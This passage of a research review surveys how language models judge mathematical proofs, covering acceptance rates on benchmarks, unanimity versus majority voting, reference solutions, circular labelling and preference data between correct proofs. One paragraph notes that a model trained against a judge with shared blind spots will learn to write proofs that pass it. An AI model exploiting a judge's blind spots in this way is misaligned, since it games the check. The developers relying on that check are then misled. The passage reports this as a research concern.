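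The weaker judges accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3%, and its other summary score implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. Even a stronger open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a proof that proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere.

More reasoning before the verdict helped. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the harmonic mean of the two rates rose from 59.7 at low reasoning effort to 70.9 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts barely helped. If most low-effort attempts miss an error, the majority vote will be wrong too.

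Models may also be poor judges of their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

Pandit and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that models were generally more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them. This is a low bar, because a model that wrote 60% of its steps correctly would also judge 60% correctly if it accepted every step.

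Newer models still tend to accept too many invalid proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and had experts with doctoral-level training label them. The table shows how some leading models of mid-2026 judged these proofs. The last two columns each combine the rates for valid and invalid proofs into an F1 score, but in the final column a verdict counts only if the judge's reasons also match the experts'.

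| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1, verdict only | F1, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Skill at writing proofs doesn't guarantee skill at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at writing proofs for undergraduate problems, yet it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave adequate reasons for only 55.1%. A developer who wants to know where a proof fails would therefore learn less from these judges than their verdicts suggest.

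The researchers deliberately chose proofs on which another model gave conflicting verdicts when it judged them repeatedly, so these scores are probably lower than they would be on typical proofs. Later models may also do better.

### One rejection or a majority?

Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge on about 2,000 expert annotations, starting from a 35-billion-parameter open model that had been one of the weakest judges in their test. The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, because the first error in a proof is often not the fatal one.

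The finished judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. Suppose one reading accepts 95% of valid proofs and 60% of invalid ones. If the readings were independent, the acceptance rates after eight readings would be

$$0.95^8 \approx 66\% \qquad\qquad 0.60^8 \approx 1.7\%$$

This rule would remove nearly all the bad proofs and a third of the good ones if a model's readings were independent. In practice, readings by one model share mistakes, so the rule removes fewer of both. With this rule, the judge scored an F1 of 82.1 on proofs it had not seen in training, well ahead of GPT-5.5.

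*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same trade-off with cheap open models. Requiring unanimity makes an acceptance more trustworthy, while majority voting recognises more of the valid proofs. Which rule is better depends on the use. A developer selecting proofs for a model to imitate can accept losing some good ones, but a student may object if a correct proof fails. The best cheap judges agreed with people on pass-or-fail verdicts as well as leading commercial models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

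### Judging with an answer sheet

A reference solution makes a judge's task easier. Ospanov and colleagues inserted errors into 48 olympiad solutions and asked models to mark them on a 0–7 scale. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model's agreement with the human marks, measured by weighted kappa, stayed below 0.70. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Agreement between two experts was 0.76.

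Some models' grades were far too high. When given the reference solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro awarded about 1.4 points too many on average, and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2.

The researchers improved some of these results by having a model argue for each of the eight possible marks, then repeatedly assess how fair those arguments were, assessing the promising ones more often. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.66, barely above the 0.64 it got from a majority vote. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't yet help with new theorems. The test also used only 48 solutions to six problems, which is too few to rank judges with similar scores.

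Research-level tests have taken both approaches. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which covers theoretical computer science, gives its judge, a cheap Gemini model, the true proof and requires three favourable verdicts out of four. According to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a similar test, that judge agreed with experts on more than 90 of 100 proofs. TCSAlgBench's own judge, GPT-5.5, sees only the problem and the submitted proof, and two of its three verdicts must be favourable. One of the researchers read ten proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but even if a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, ten random ones would all be correct about 6% of the time. The researcher's check also didn't cover rejected proofs.

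Formal tools can help even when nobody formalizes the whole proof. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 88.3% of olympiad-style proofs correctly by itself and 93.7% with a system that adds evidence from formal checks. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote those proofs, and its mistakes are probably easier to catch than those of current models.

Some researchers still prefer human graders for graduate-level work. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, uses a model judge for questions with fixed answers but has three experienced university graders mark its 11 proof problems.

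### Judges that learn from other judges

Yang and colleagues trained their judge on other models' verdicts, and DeepSeek trained its judge in the final rounds on labels from earlier versions of the same system. Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 repaired proofs to their training data after models, including GPT-5.5, had approved them. If the labelling models all miss the same kind of error, the new judge can learn to miss it too, and a test that treats similar models' verdicts as correct won't reveal the problem.

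Circular labelling doesn't always produce a poor judge. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, and unanimous, audited verdicts can be more accurate than those of any single model. This probably explains why ProofVerifier-32B outperformed two of its teachers. Shared mistakes are more dangerous. If all the labelling models accept proofs that check a few cases and then assert the general result, the new judge will learn to accept them too, and a model trained to pass that judge's checks will learn to write them.

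A human audit removes the circularity only for errors that appear in the sample and that the auditors notice. Yang and colleagues' audit covered proofs by particular models, so a new model's proofs would need a new audit. Auditors may also need to read some proofs before seeing a model's analysis, so that the analysis doesn't bias them.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with ordinary preference data that gives some idea of how much human checking contributes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they collected 40 million existing comparisons, covering general chat as well as mathematics and code, and tried to remove or correct the bad ones. Human annotators checked a small share. Model judges labelled many more, guided by similar examples that people had already checked, and reward models helped filter the rest.

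The researchers tested parts of this process in one early round and measured the trained reward model's average score on several benchmarks. Filtering new data with model judges alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised the score 2.3 points above that of the starting reward model. With human curation, the score was 0.9 points higher when the model judges were shown similar human-checked examples than when they labeled unaided.

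"Human" curation here included a good deal of help from machines, as a second comparison shows.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting point) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with model-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

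Annotators working alone added only 0.4 points. The three datasets in this comparison differed by up to 0.6 points before annotation, so that gain may not be real. The full procedure let annotators consult models specialised in mathematics or code, but the annotators had to make the final decision themselves. On this evidence, people and models labelled better together than either did alone, though the experiment didn't measure mathematics separately.

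Many of the original labels also seem to have been backwards. When the researchers swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in pairs they had discarded and added these pairs to the training data, the average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

That reward model did well at mathematics for its size. Before the swapped pairs were added, it picked the right answer in 89.3% of the mathematical comparisons in JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, while OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort scored 87.5%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 56 pairs, so the difference is a single pair.

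### Choosing between correct solutions

A reader may reasonably prefer one correct proof to another because it is shorter, uses simpler ideas or avoids pages of algebra. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compare models on such qualities using 382 competition problems. They compare two solutions only when both are correct, because they found that models that fail to solve a problem often write incorrect solutions that look elegant. Without this condition, weak models would have earned high marks for style.

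To measure conciseness, the researchers ask a model to shorten a proof as far as possible without changing the argument, then divide the original word count by the new one. If one proof shrinks from 700 words to 200 and another from 300 to 200, their ratios are 3.5 and 1.5, and the second is more concise. Differences of 10% or less count as a tie. The ratio measures padding, so it doesn't penalise a proof for needing many steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions had an average ratio of 3.5.

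A model judge compares the proofs directly on two other qualities: how little calculation a proof needs and how easy its ideas are to follow. Petrov and colleagues don't treat either end of these scales as better for everyone. An expert may want the shortest argument, while a student needs the steps it leaves out. A long calculation is tedious to read but may leave fewer gaps than a clever shortcut. An annotator's preference is therefore useful only if the developer knows what kind of reader it represents, and asking "which proof is better?" mixes different readers' preferences together.

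Most measures of these qualities also correlated only weakly with the share of problems a model solved, so a developer who rewards correctness alone can't expect good exposition to follow. Instructions could change each quality of a single proof, but this often reduced correctness moderately.

To filter for correctness, the researchers used problems with known final answers, checked the answer first, and then asked a model whether each step had adequate support. On 200 solutions, this filter was right 93.5% of the time, measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts after people had resolved the disagreements, so a few of the comparisons may have included a wrong proof.

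In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on preferences between correct solutions. They generated several reasoning traces for each problem, kept those with correct final answers, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare them in pairs. The comparison covered whether the overall structure was coherent and free of needless detours, and whether the individual steps were valid and free of repetition. They presented each pair in both orders and kept only consistent preferences, which left 103,000 pairs for training with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

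Adding this reward to reinforcement learning improved performance by up to 3.9%, and using it to choose among finished traces improved results by up to 19.3%. These are the best cases, but they ease the worry that preferring the more direct of two correct solutions could discourage useful checking. Zhang and colleagues' criteria penalise only redundant checking, and the reward supplements the check on the final answer.

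Their filter checks only final answers, so a "chosen" trace can still contain a mistake in its steps. The preferences come from a model, but human annotators could make these comparisons instead, which would suit them better than checking the proofs. Readers who have been told that two proofs are sound can judge from their own experience which was easier to follow.
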